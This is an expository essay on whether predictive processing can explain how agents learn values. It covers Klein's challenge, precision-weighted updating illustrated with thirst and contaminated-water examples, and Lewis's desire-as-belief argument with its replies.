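# Learning values from experience in predictive processing: fixed and revisable priors

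## Predictive processing and the Humean view of motivation

Predictive processing is the theory, in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and reducing the errors in those predictions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy are among its best-known proponents, and they apply it to action as well as perception. Its account of perception is easy enough to accept, since what people see depends partly on what they expect to see, but its account of action is stranger. On this theory, a thirsty person reaches for a glass of water because her brain predicts that she is holding it, and her arm moves to make the prediction true.

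Most philosophers of action explain the same reach with two states of mind, a desire for a drink and a belief that the glass holds one. This view goes back to David Hume. The two accounts differ most sharply over learning. People learn where the water is, but they also learn what they like, what makes them ill and what they care about. It is not obvious how a creature that acts by holding on to its predictions could learn these last three things.

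### Predictions, errors and precision

The thirsty person senses only patterns of light, some pressure on her fingertips and a dry mouth, each of which could have several causes. The clear liquid she sees might be gin rather than water, and her dry mouth might come from nerves. In *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, Wiese and Metzinger describe perception as the problem of working back from such effects to their hidden causes, which no one can do without prior information.

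The generative model contains that information. It is the agent's internal model of how hidden states of the world and body produce what she senses. Given a hypothesis (there is a glass of water at arm's length), the model predicts what she should see and feel. The prediction error is the difference between this prediction and what she senses. If the error is large, the hypothesis was probably poor, so the brain adjusts it, then predicts and compares again.

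A prior is the probability that an agent assigns to a hypothesis before the current evidence comes in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, to give an updated probability, the posterior. Exact Bayesian calculation is often intractable, but Wiese and Metzinger explain that it can be approximated by reducing prediction error step by step.

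How far should an error move the estimate? That depends on precision, the inverse of the variance. A signal that scatters widely has low precision, and a signal that hardly varies has high precision. In the simplest case the prior and the signal both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Let the prior have mean m₀ and precision p₀, and let the observation be s, with precision pₛ. The posterior mean m is then the average of the two, weighted by precision:

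m = (p₀ · m₀ + pₛ · s) / (p₀ + pₛ)

The same equation, rearranged, shows what happens to the error:

m = m₀ + [pₛ / (p₀ + pₛ)] · (s − m₀)

The last bracket is the prediction error, and the fraction before it is the share of that error that enters the estimate. Suppose the thirsty person's brain tracks her hydration on a scale from 0 to 100. Her prior is 80, and the signal from her body is 50. If the two are equally precise, the estimate falls to 65. If the prior is nine times as precise as the signal, the estimate falls only to 77, and if it is ninety-nine times as precise, only to 79.7.

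An agent with a very precise prior treats contrary evidence as noise, which is often sensible. Yon, Heyes and Press note in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that it suits an agent whose senses are currently unreliable, or whose world is stable enough for the past to be a good guide. In an unfamiliar or fast-changing place, the agent does better to trust the incoming signal. They also point out that precision is zero-sum. The weights on prior and signal in the formula always add up to one, so giving the prior more weight means giving the signal less.

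### Two ways to remove an error

Our thirsty person has a prior of 80 and a signal of 50. She can remove the mismatch by revising her prediction and concluding that she is dehydrated. Or she can keep the prediction and change the world to match it, by drinking until the signal rises to 80. Perception works in the first way and action in the second. Active inference is the branch of predictive processing that treats action as another way to reduce prediction error.

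The instruction to reduce error does not determine whether she revises the prior or changes the signal, because either would make the two match. That depends on their relative precision. If the ratio is ninety-nine to one in favour of the prior, revision removes only 0.3 of the 30 points of error. Only a change in the signal can remove the other 29.7, so she has to drink. If the ratio is reversed, revision removes nearly all of the error, leaving almost none to make her reach for the glass.

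*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, describes how a prediction can work as a motor command. When a person reaches for a glass, her brain predicts the signals of muscle and joint position that it would receive if her hand were already around the glass. Those signals do not arrive. In the last step from prediction to movement, the resulting error triggers reflexes in the spinal cord, which contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction.

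Until the hand arrives, though, the prediction is false. If she gave full weight to the signals from her arm, she would correct the prediction and sit still. Proponents therefore assume that an agent lowers the precision of those signals while she moves. Yon and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with experiments in which people reaching for a target correct their movement partway through, after something unexpectedly disturbs it. To do that, they must perceive where the hand is while aiming to have it somewhere else. This does not refute the theory. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may combine the two roles, but they claim that not every level can.

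### What Humeans say about the glass of water

In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On his account, someone who expects pleasure or pain from something feels an inclination or aversion towards it, and then reasons about how to bring it about or prevent it. Her reasoning directs the impulse but does not produce it. If she cares about neither a cause nor its effect, learning that one produces the other will not move her to act.

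Hume also claimed that a passion, unlike a belief, is not a copy of anything and so cannot be an inaccurate one. He wrote that his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Reason therefore cannot contradict a passion itself. It can only show that the passion rests on a false supposition, or that the means chosen to satisfy it will not work.

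Donald Davidson gave the view its standard modern form in 1963. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sums it up in two claims. First, an agent's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Second, the attitude and belief together cause the action. Davidson defended the second claim by noting that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A guest may be thirsty, know that her glass holds water, and drink only because the host has proposed a toast. Davidson thought causation was the only plausible explanation of the difference between her and a guest who drinks from thirst.

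Junker and colleagues state the Humean theory of motivation as three claims: explaining why someone does one thing to get another requires both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires have motivational force. They use "desire" broadly, for any attitude in favour of something, from a craving to the judgement that an act is admirable.

This leaves open what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the most widely held answer: to desire a drink is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get a drink. Other theorists tie desire to pleasure, or to the role of some representations in reward-based learning. A Humean could accept any of these accounts, but not the view that desiring something is just believing it to be good, because that would make desires beliefs.

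### Direction of fit

Philosophers now use an example from Elizabeth Anscombe to distinguish beliefs from desires. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket does not match his own list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If it does not match the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake in his record and, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, corrects it by changing the list. This difference is called direction of fit. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, which means that they should change when they do not match the world, while desires have a world-to-mind direction, which means that the world should change to match them.

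Michael Smith tried to turn the metaphor into a test. He proposed that if someone believes p, a perception that p is false tends to remove the belief. If she desires p, her desire tends to outlast the same perception and dispose her to make p true. For example, when someone who wants a full glass of water sees that her glass is empty, she stops believing it is full but still wants a full one, and may well go to the tap to fill it.

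Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, doubt that Smith's test works. In one of their examples, Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he stays sure even when he sees huge black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. By Smith's test, his belief starts to look like a desire. In another, Sue really wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but her desire disappears whenever they start losing. Sobel and Copp also question the word "perception". If it means something that the person already believes, the test uses the idea of belief to explain belief. If it means a mere appearance, the person may dismiss it, as an experienced driver dismisses the puddles that seem to lie on a hot dry road.

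In predictive processing, high precision makes a prior resistant to evidence. Fred's conviction is highly resistant to evidence, yet it does not make him do anything about the weather. Such resistance alone therefore cannot turn a prediction into a desire. Smith's test also requires a disposition to bring p about, which must have another source.

### Why a theory built on prediction looks anti-Humean

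Humeans explain a person's reaching for a glass of water by a desire and a belief, whereas predictive processing theorists explain it only by her predictions that her body is well hydrated and that her hand is around the glass. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write in *Controlled Optimism* that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Yon and colleagues illustrate the view with a hungry rat at a lever. The rat predicts that its hunger will soon be gone, so it also predicts that it will press the lever, and this second prediction moves its paw.

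As Junker and colleagues point out, an anti-Humean can accept that people sometimes change their minds to fit the world and sometimes change the world to fit their minds. She denies only that a different kind of state is responsible for each. Van de Cruys and colleagues go further and treat direction of fit as a matter of degree, which varies with the agent's confidence that she can reach the predicted state by acting. In their example, a child sees herself as brilliant at mathematics. This self-image works as a goal at first, but becomes belief-like when she discovers that she is not that good and revises it.

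They also have an answer to the problem that Fred raises. Unlike predictions about the weather, precise predictions about the position of one's own body can set the muscles moving. The generative model also includes expectations about when to act and when to update. *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* (Dewhurst, 2017) likewise leaves this choice to higher-level predictions about the best way to reduce error in the situation. That is reasonable, but it leaves much to explain. Junker and colleagues warn that if the account relies on someone adjusting precision to suit her purposes, it has covertly reintroduced those purposes.

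The word "belief" causes confusion here. In Bayesian modelling a belief is a probability distribution, whereas in everyday talk, as Dewhurst notes, one either believes a thing or does not. He adds that predictions in this theory describe the world and also motivate action, which everyday beliefs are not supposed to do. So a prior that modellers call a belief may not be a belief in the Humean's sense. Junker and colleagues think a state's direction of fit depends on the architecture around it. They also think that newer models, which score plans by their "expected free energy" against separately stored preferences, contain desires in all but name.

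Critics doubt that prediction alone can explain motivation. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein takes seriously the old puzzle of why an agent that only wants to avoid surprise does not shut itself in a dark room, and he judges predictive coding's existing solutions either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. Yon and colleagues appeal to drug addiction, in which people can feel a strong compulsion to take a substance without expecting any pleasure from it. Addiction shows that expecting pleasure and being driven to act are separable, but a defender can reply that the drive is a prediction about what one will do, while the expected pleasure is a prediction about how it will feel.

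### Three things that "learning a value" can mean

The thirsty person might learn that the tap in the corridor works. This is learning a means to an end, because it changes her view of how to get what she wants without changing what she wants. Hume covered this case when he said that someone who wills an action because she thinks it will produce what she desires becomes indifferent to it once she finds that it will not. Everyone in this debate can account for this kind of learning. In predictive processing, it is an ordinary update to the generative model, and the prior that keeps her looking for water does not change.

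She might instead try an unfamiliar drink, find it delicious or disgusting, and so learn from experience that an outcome is good or bad for her. This may take very little experience. Junker and colleagues observe that a single bite is often enough to tell whether one likes a dish. Many cognitive scientists distinguish this from learning the means to an outcome. Yon and colleagues describe models with one set of associations between actions and outcomes, and another between outcomes and values.

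Humeans can describe the second kind of learning in two ways. Hume imagined wanting a fruit for its excellent taste and losing the desire as soon as someone convinced him of his mistake. He counted this as the correction of a false supposition, and presumably he still liked good tastes as much as before. That description seems right when someone else tells us how the fruit tastes, but it fits a first mouthful less well. A person trying the fruit may have had no opinion about its taste beforehand, and her pleasure or disgust is a reaction to the taste, distinct from any belief about what the fruit is like.

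Lastly, what she wants for its own sake might change. Suppose she first keeps a religious fast to please her parents, and over the years comes to care about fasting itself. She now leaves the glass alone even when her parents would never know. She need not have learned anything new about water or about what pleases her.

It is not always clear whether someone has learned about means or changed the prediction that drives her action. If the thirsty person hears that the tap water is contaminated and stops drinking it, she may have learned only that this water is a bad means to staying well. But if her action-driving prediction specifies drinking from the tap, then that prediction has to change.

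The dispute over predictive processing concerns the second and third kinds, in which experience changes which outcomes an agent seeks or avoids. "Value learning" here refers only to these two. In both, experience must change the state that drives the action. If that state is a prior precise enough to get her out of her chair whenever she is thirsty, the weighted average above implies that one foul mouthful will hardly shift it. Klein argues that this conflict poses a dilemma for the whole theory.

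## The conflict between driving action and learning values

The philosopher Colin Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, argues that predictive processing cannot explain both how people act and how they learn values. As Junker and colleagues report it, his argument comes down to three premises:

1. A prediction drives action only if prediction error cannot revise it.
2. To learn that something is no longer worth seeking, an agent must revise the prediction that drives her to seek it.
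3. One rule, Bayesian updating, governs every revision of a prediction.

People act on what they value, and they also learn new values. If predictions play the role of values, then the same prediction must be closed to revision to drive action and open to revision for people to learn.

The first two premises do not contradict each other, because a prediction might resist most evidence but yield to one particular kind. The third premise, that every revision follows Bayes' rule, rules this out. Klein argues that under this rule, a prediction that the right evidence can revise can also be revised by the wrong evidence.

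Proponents of predictive processing have reasons to accept all three premises. If error could easily revise the prediction, the agent would change her mind and stay in her chair. If she acts only on predictions, a change in what she seeks must be a change in a prediction. Klein's unpublished letter *Predictive Processing* (2020) lists what the theory leaves out: "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". Much of the theory's appeal comes from the claim that a single process explains the whole mind, which is hard to reconcile with a second rule for revising values.

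Yon and colleagues derive a similar conflict from the fact that precision is zero-sum, concluding that "predictions that operate as desires cannot simultaneously operate as (evidence-sensitive) beliefs". Their objection covers only predictions that do both at the same time, so it would not apply to one that was stubborn on Monday and sensitive to evidence on Tuesday. Klein's objection still would, because he could ask what made the prediction change on Tuesday and why it did not change on Monday.

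### Drought and contaminated water

In the example, the agent predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction is about what she does, whereas in other versions of the theory she predicts the state she will be in, such as being well hydrated. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein noted an advantage of predicting actions. Many proponents hold that a person perceives whatever her brain currently predicts. If her brain predicted the goal state, she would have to hallucinate that she had already reached it in order to move towards it, which Klein calls absurd. If it predicts her actions, she can perceive her thirst accurately and see her progress in relieving it.

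Suppose a person is lost in dry country and has almost nothing to drink for days. Her experience contradicts the prediction that she will drink when thirsty, but she should keep the prediction because it keeps her looking for water. Now suppose she is at home and a notice on the tap warns that the water is contaminated. In this case she should give up the prediction at once, or at least stop acting on it.

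The weighted average from the account of precision shows how hard it is to get both cases right. Let a score from 0 to 1 stand for how reliably she drinks when she is thirsty, and let her prior have a mean of 1. On a bad day she drinks only one time in five, so she observes 0.2, and this observation has a precision of 4. If her prior has a precision of 1, her new estimate is

(1 × 1 + 4 × 0.2) / (1 + 4) = 0.36

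A single bad day has nearly persuaded her that she is someone who goes thirsty. Revision has removed four-fifths of the error and left little to send her looking for water. If her prior has a precision of 400, the result is very different:

(400 × 1 + 4 × 0.2) / (400 + 4) = 0.992

Revision has now removed about 1 per cent of the error, and she can remove the rest only by finding a drink. This prior drives action, but it changes very slowly with experience. The estimate takes 100 observations to move halfway from 1 to 0.2, because only then is their combined precision equal to the prior's. At one observation a day, that is more than three months.

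| Precision of the prior | Estimate after one observation | Estimate after three | Observations needed to move at least halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 4 |
| 400 | 0.992 | 0.977 | 100 |

Her learning slows as she goes on, because each observation adds its precision to the estimate. After 100 observations the estimate has a precision of 800, and moving it half of the remaining distance takes another 200. If the water instead became plentiful again after the first 100, she would also need 200 good days to reverse half of the change in her estimate.

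A moderately precise prior does not help. With a prior precision of 16, she is halfway to giving up after four days in dry country, but she would also need four observations of the contaminated tap to learn as much from it. The formula does not include the reason for an observation, so if the drought and the contamination both reach her as a score of 0.2 with a precision of 4, they move her estimate by the same amount, whatever precision her prior has.

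The news about the tap would need a precision of 1,600 to lower the stubborn prior to 0.36 in one step. A modeller can choose that value, but precision is supposed to measure how reliable a signal is. Someone who has been lost for three days is at least as sure that she has not been drinking as she is that a notice on a tap is accurate.

### Why the rule cannot be Bayesian

The obvious fix is to add a rule that revises the prediction when the water turns out to be contaminated. Klein claims that this rule cannot be Bayesian updating. Junker and colleagues explain that if the prediction were generally open to Bayesian revision, a long period of thirst without drinking would count as evidence against it.

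Going thirsty without drinking would be very good evidence against the hypothesis that she drinks when she is thirsty. Suppose that a day of thirst without a drink has a probability of 0.05 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each such day divides the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 16, the ratio of these probabilities. Even if she began with odds of a million to one in its favour, five such days would bring them down to roughly even.

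The notice on the tap, by contrast, depends on the state of the pipes and not on her habits, so it is about equally probable whether or not she is someone who drinks when thirsty. By Bayes' rule, it should leave the odds roughly unchanged. The rule therefore gives the two pieces of evidence the wrong weights for her purposes. Following it, she would abandon the prediction in the drought, when she needs it, and keep it at the tap, where acting on it could make her ill.

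The mismatch arises because Bayes' rule tracks whether a prediction is true. At the tap, she needs to know whether drinking is still a good idea, and evidence about that need not be evidence about what she will do. A rule that responded only to whether drinking is a good idea, and ignored what she will do, would do what the example requires, but it would not be a rule for making predictions accurate.

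### Exception clauses

Someone who wants to keep the Bayesian rule can try putting the exception into the prediction: "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water". The notice then doesn't contradict the prediction. The thirsty person stops drinking because the prediction does not apply to contaminated water, and the prediction remains as hard to revise as before.

But one clause is not enough. She also should not drink if a surgeon has told her to fast before an operation, or if the only bottle belongs to a sick child. These exceptions have exceptions too. Contaminated water may be fine once boiled, and if there is no other water within three days' walk, it might be better to drink it unboiled. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, and twenty produce more than a million. Junker and colleagues describe the number of conditions as virtually infinite,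 even for relatively simple creatures, and find it highly implausible that our beliefs are this complex.

Choosing between actions raises the same difficulty. An agent with only predictions needs a conditional prediction for each set of circumstances, specifying which of the available actions she will perform. An agent who represents both how likely an outcome is and how good it would be can compare the options. If someone offers her a new drink, she can compare it with all the others once she has a probability and a value for it.

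Klein compares theories that have only one kind of mental state to universal Turing machines. These machines can carry out any computation, and they can have very few internal states and symbols, but then someone has to encode the inputs in a very complicated way. The machine's simplicity is therefore no reason to think that minds work like it. Similarly, a theory with only one kind of mental state may have moved the complexity into the contents of those states.

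It is also unclear where the clauses would come from. She cannot acquire them by letting errors revise the prediction, because a prediction that errors can revise would not drive her to act. She would need to have them from the start, but nobody is born with expectations about lead pipes or notices from the water company. Klein doubts that people come equipped with expectations suited to nearly every scenario, since they so clearly adapt to changes in what is worth having.

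Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, make a related complaint about the optimistic biases that some proponents build into the predictive brain. They compare this approach with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reinforcement. Once behaviourists needed a separate self-reinforcer for every act they could not otherwise explain, their theory risked being either false or trivially true. An innate list of exceptions carries the same risk, since a theorist could always add another exception after seeing what people do.

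A single general clause, such as "unless drinking would be bad for me", could replace the list, but it leaves open what counts as bad. The clause reintroduces desires if "bad" means whatever the agent does not want, and it is wrong about some people if "bad" means whatever threatens the agent's survival. Sun and Firestone point out that an ascetic may look forward to a day of solitary meditation when others would hope for a feast with friends, and they conclude that evolutionary drives alone cannot determine which outcomes a person favours.

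### Contamination as a hidden state

The list of exceptions seems more manageable if the exceptions are part of the generative model instead of the prediction. The model already represents hidden states of the world, and one of these can be whether the tap water is contaminated. She can then infer this from evidence, as she does other hidden states.

Suppose she starts out thinking that there is a 1 per cent chance of contamination. If the water is contaminated, there is a 90 per cent chance that she will see a notice, and if it is clean, the chance is 0.1 per cent. When she sees one, Bayes' rule gives

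(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90

If she predicts that she will drink clean water and leave contaminated water alone, ordinary Bayesian updating on a single notice lowers her expectation of drinking from this tap from 99 per cent to about 10 per cent. A week lost in the desert, however, is equally likely whether her tap at home is contaminated or clean, so it leaves her estimate of contamination at 1 per cent.

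This also removes most of the clauses. Lead, bacteria and a dead sheep upstream all raise the probability of the same hidden state. If she has learned that contaminated water makes people ill, and has a stubborn prediction that she will stay well, she can work out that she should leave contaminated water alone without a separate prediction about it. The innateness objection is then much weaker, since she can learn about lead pipes in the ordinary way and only a few very general predictions need to be fixed.

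So the contaminated tap does not, by itself, show that the revising rule must be non-Bayesian. But the prediction that she drinks clean water when she is thirsty still needs high precision, so that a drought does not revise it. Adding the availability of water as another hidden state would explain the dry days, but it would also remove her drive to look for water. If she predicted drinking only when water was available, having none would produce no error.

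She also needs a model that already contains the right hidden state. *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* argues that current accounts of how brains learn the structure of their models mistakenly treat this learning as parameter estimation in a fixed state space. Parameter estimation adjusts the numbers attached to states the model already has. It can teach someone how often tap water is contaminated, but it can't give her the idea of contamination if she has never had it.

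The most important limit is that she learns only about means from the notice. When she tries an unfamiliar drink and finds it disgusting, or comes over the years to care about fasting for its own sake, there may be no hidden fact about the water for her to infer. A modeller could treat her likes and dislikes as hidden states, but would then have to say what counts as evidence about them. Klein's argument is therefore stronger than his example, because it applies best to changes in what someone wants for its own sake, where a better model of the world does not obviously help.

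### How a Humean handles the case

For a Humean, a thirsty person's desire for water is not a claim about how often she drinks, so days without water are not evidence against it, and the desire does not have to be protected from them. She can correctly believe that she has had nothing to drink since Tuesday and want water even more.

When she hears about the contamination, she can change her preferences without changing her other beliefs. In Junker and colleagues' version, she now strongly prefers drinks from a shop to water from the tap. Klein takes this idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief).

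Suppose quenching her thirst is worth 10 to her, falling ill −50, and leaving the glass alone 0. Contaminated water would quench her thirst and then make her ill. With a 1 per cent chance of contamination, drinking has an expected value of 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.5, so she drinks. With a 90 per cent chance, it is 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −35, so she does not. Her preference between the tap and the shop has reversed, although she values relief and health as much as before. If instead she tries a new drink and finds it foul, she values its taste less, but her estimates of what is in the glass can stay the same.

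This is a clear advantage, but the Humean theory only leaves room for values to change without any change in beliefs. It does not specify how much one foul mouthful should lower a value, or why it should do so at all. A Humean needs a theory of learning to explain that. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, is one candidate, and Junker and colleagues note that it represents probabilities and values separately, as the Humean would expect.

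### Which premise each reply denies

Proponents of fixed motivating priors deny that learning a value requires revising them. They can treat the contaminated tap as a case of learning about means, and hope to treat other cases the same way. The question does not arise in some models. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) describes goals as set-points, which are mathematically prior beliefs, and takes them as given from outside the model. This is sensible for studying how an arm reaches its target, but it does not explain where the target came from.

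A second group denies that a prediction must be closed to revision to drive action. Taken literally, that premise is too strong, because no finite precision makes a prior immune to evidence. Enough evidence would revise even the prior with a precision of 400, which only has to last until she reaches the tap. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call the predictions that take priority "first priors" and argue that feelings help to shift precision between predictions as the context changes. On this kind of view, a prediction could resist revision while she is searching for water and be open to it at other times. Its defenders still have to explain why the prediction becomes open to revision after one foul mouthful but not after three days without water.

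Others reply by separating preferences from beliefs. *Active Inference* (2026), a proposal for assessing agency in AI systems, treats an agent's estimates of hidden states as its beliefs and a separate set of preferences over observations as its desires. If those preferences have their own, non-Bayesian learning rule, as Junker and colleagues recommend, then this reply implies that no single Bayesian rule governs all revision.

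Another option is to separate the two stores and keep the single rule. *Active inference* (2019) describes simulated agents that start with no definite preferences and learn them from experience through standard Bayesian updates. On this account, driving action does not require resistance to error. The agent chooses plans by comparing their likely outcomes with its preferences, which it can do while those preferences are still changing. But an agent that learns to prefer whatever it often experiences might learn from a long drought to prefer being thirsty. Whether another Bayesian rule could avoid this is disputed.

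Behaviour alone may not show which of these replies is right. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) compares two ways for a modelled agent to prioritise a bodily need: changing the precision of signals from inside its body, or changing its preferences. Both can lead to the same survival. Preferences play no part in the learning rule, but changing them still affected what the agent learned about its own body, because an agent committed to relieving one need passes through a narrower range of bodily states. The paper suggests also measuring things such as the agent's uncertainty, how close it comes to its physiological limits and the range of states it experiences.

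## Lewis's argument that values vary independently of beliefs

Klein borrows an idea from two papers by Lewis, "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996). The papers contain two ideas that are easily confused. The first is that desires are contingent. Junker and colleagues explain that people may have uncommon desires or lack common ones, and that no belief makes any particular desire necessary. The second is a mathematical proof that a certain equation between desire and belief cannot hold for every rational agent. Philosophers have argued about the proof for decades, but Klein's challenge depends only on the contingency of desire.

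### Desire as belief about the good

One objection to the Humean theory is that people sometimes act against their desires because they think it is right to do so. In Lewis's example, someone votes to hire a candidate she can't stand over one she would love to have as a colleague, because the first is slightly better at philosophy. Lewis replied that wanting to hire the best candidate is also a desire, though a cold one. Hume had similarly called some passions "calm".

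If "desire" is this broad, an anti-Humean can hardly claim that people act without desires. She can claim instead that some beliefs necessarily bring desires with them, so that nobody could believe that something would be good and not want it. Lewis turned this claim into an equation:

V(A) = C(Å)

Here A is any proposition, such as "it rains tomorrow", and Å (pronounced "A halo") is the proposition that A would be good. C is the agent's credence, from 0 to 1. (In active inference, C instead stands for preferred outcomes.) V measures how much she desires A, which Lewis also scaled from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that this equation holds for every rational credence function.

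Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that "good" need not mean "objectively good" here. Å could be the proposition that A would satisfy the agent's own desires, so someone who thinks all value is subjective might also want the equation to be true.

To test the equation, Lewis needed an independent account of V, which he took from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory:

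V(A) = Σ C(w | A) · v(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, which are complete ways that things could be. Here v(w) is the value of w, and C(w | A) is the agent's credence in w supposing that A is true. Decision theorists call the sum evidential expected value. It measures roughly how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true.

### Four equally likely worlds

Suppose a host may serve an unfamiliar drink tonight. Let A be the proposition that he serves it, and Å the proposition that it would be good if he did. A guest considers all four combinations of truth values for A and Å equally likely.

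| World | Does he serve it? | Would that be good? | Value | Credence at first | Credence after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | No | No | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

World 3 has a value of 0 because the guests miss a good drink, and World 4 has a value of 1 because they avoid a bad one. Neither counts toward V(A), which averages only over worlds where he serves the drink.

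At first the equation holds. The guest's credence in Å is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If he serves the drink, Worlds 1 and 2 are equally likely, so V(A) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

Then a friend of the host tells her that if the drink doesn't appear, it would have been good. This is logically equivalent to "A or Å" and rules out only World 4. The guest updates by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule, so she drops World 4 and scales up her other credences in proportion. Each remaining world now has a credence of 1/3, so her credence in Å rises to 2/3. But Worlds 1 and 2 are still equally likely, so V(A) is still 1/2 and the equation no longer holds.

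The friend's remark is about how good the drink is if the host leaves it in the cupboard. How much the guest should want him to serve it depends on how good it is if he does serve it, and she has learned nothing about that. A entails "A or Å", so learning "A or Å" cannot change any credence conditional on A.

Lewis's own proof is more general. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams, 2010) sets it out step by step. Learning A leaves V(A) unchanged, because V(A) already supposes that A is true. If the equation is to hold both before and after the agent learns A, then C(Å | A) must equal C(Å). Learning that the host is serving the drink must therefore not change her credence that serving it is good. Even if her credences meet this condition at first, they no longer do once she learns "A or Å".

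Lewis's argument works even if the four worlds are not equally likely, as long as each has some credence. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the gap between the two sides of the equation can be large, so the argument also works against the weaker claims that desire is nearly equal to belief about the good, or proportional to it.

The argument makes several assumptions:

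- Evidential expected value is the right measure of desire.
- The values of fully specified worlds stay fixed while credences change.
- A rational agent updates by conditionalization.
- "A or Å" is something that she could learn, and her credences are still rational afterwards.
- Å is the same proposition before and after she learns it.

### Why Lewis kept the values of worlds fixed

Lewis argued that values are fixed because a fully specified world already includes the truth about what is good. He asked how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer excruciating pain forever. He felt he had to answer that this would be good. His opinion that pain is not good gave him a reason to think the case wildly improbable, but not to value it less. On this view, new information can change how likely someone thinks each world is, but not how much they value it.

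Bradley and Stefánsson object that such a world would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone who thinks it would be good if it rained tomorrow may have no view on whether it would be good for rain to be good. They also argue that Jeffrey's own theory rules out fixed values. If V measures how welcome some news would be, it depends on what the agent already expects. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day will not be excited to hear it. For the same reason, Jeffrey gave a constant value to tautologies, which are true whatever happens and so are never news.

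At first, the average value of the guest's four worlds is 1/2. Once she rules out World 4, the average of the other three is 1/3. To keep the value of a tautology at 1/2, she has to add 1/6 to the value of every world, which raises V(A) from 1/2 to 2/3. Her new credence in Å is also 2/3, so the equation holds for A after all.

The equation fails for world 1, though, which now has a value of 7/6, because no credence can be greater than 1. Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple equation for a similar reason. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and may drown. An onlooker is nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob, but she finds saving both about twice as desirable as saving either one. The equation then requires her credence that saving both would be good to be nearly twice a number already close to 1. They conclude that goodness must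 come in more than two degrees, and they show that versions of the thesis with many degrees are consistent with decision theory if the content of propositions about value can change.

Bradley and Stefánsson seem right that Lewis's assumption does not fit Jeffrey's theory. But adding 1/6 to the value of every world does not change how the guest ranks them, so this kind of change in value does not help to explain how anyone comes to like something she used to dislike.

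### Changing the equation

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed an alternative equation, V(A) = C(Å | A), which sets the desire for A equal to the credence that A is good on the supposition that A is true. For the guest, both sides equal 1/2 before and after the news.

*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) reconstructs Lewis's reply that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = C(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Lewis called this "Desire by Necessity" and did not try to refute it, but he thought it was the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism because it gives every rational agent the same ultimate aim. Two rational people with the same credences could never want different things. Campbell answers that each agent might use a different proposition in place of G as her yardstick. Two people with identical credences could then want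 different things, but only because they use different yardsticks, and a Humean could reasonably call that a difference in desire.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, and that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this. The drawback, Williams explains, is that Broome's version requires only value judgements about complete outcomes to motivate, whereas an anti-Humean would also like to say that believing it good to give this money to charity can motivate someone to give it. Broome's thesis may also be vulnerable to results like Lewis's. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, treats it as the same thesis as Desire by Necessity, and proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

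Hájek and Pettit keep the equation but let Å change with the agent's state of mind. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", then the content of her belief that something is good depends partly on her attitudes, and Å can change as her credences do. In the guest's case, no such change can satisfy the equation. With three worlds at 1/3 each, every proposition has a credence of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and none of these equals V(A). Hájek and Pettit recognise that values can fall between the available credences. Dividing the worlds more finely would fix this. For instance, if a coin toss split World 3 into two equally likely halves, World 1 and one half of World 3 would have a total credence of 1/2.

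Lewis thought this victory was too easy, because some proposition will nearly always have the right credence, and nothing makes it the proposition that A is objectively good. Disagreement is also a familiar problem. If the guest calls the drink good and the host calls it bad, each is only reporting an attitude, so they do not contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit think that people can still argue usefully if they assume that their minds work alike, so that a difference in attitude is a sign that one of them has gone wrong. But they concede that their escape may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view, since he presumably wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world that does not depend on those desires, and a belief about what one approves of is not such a belief.

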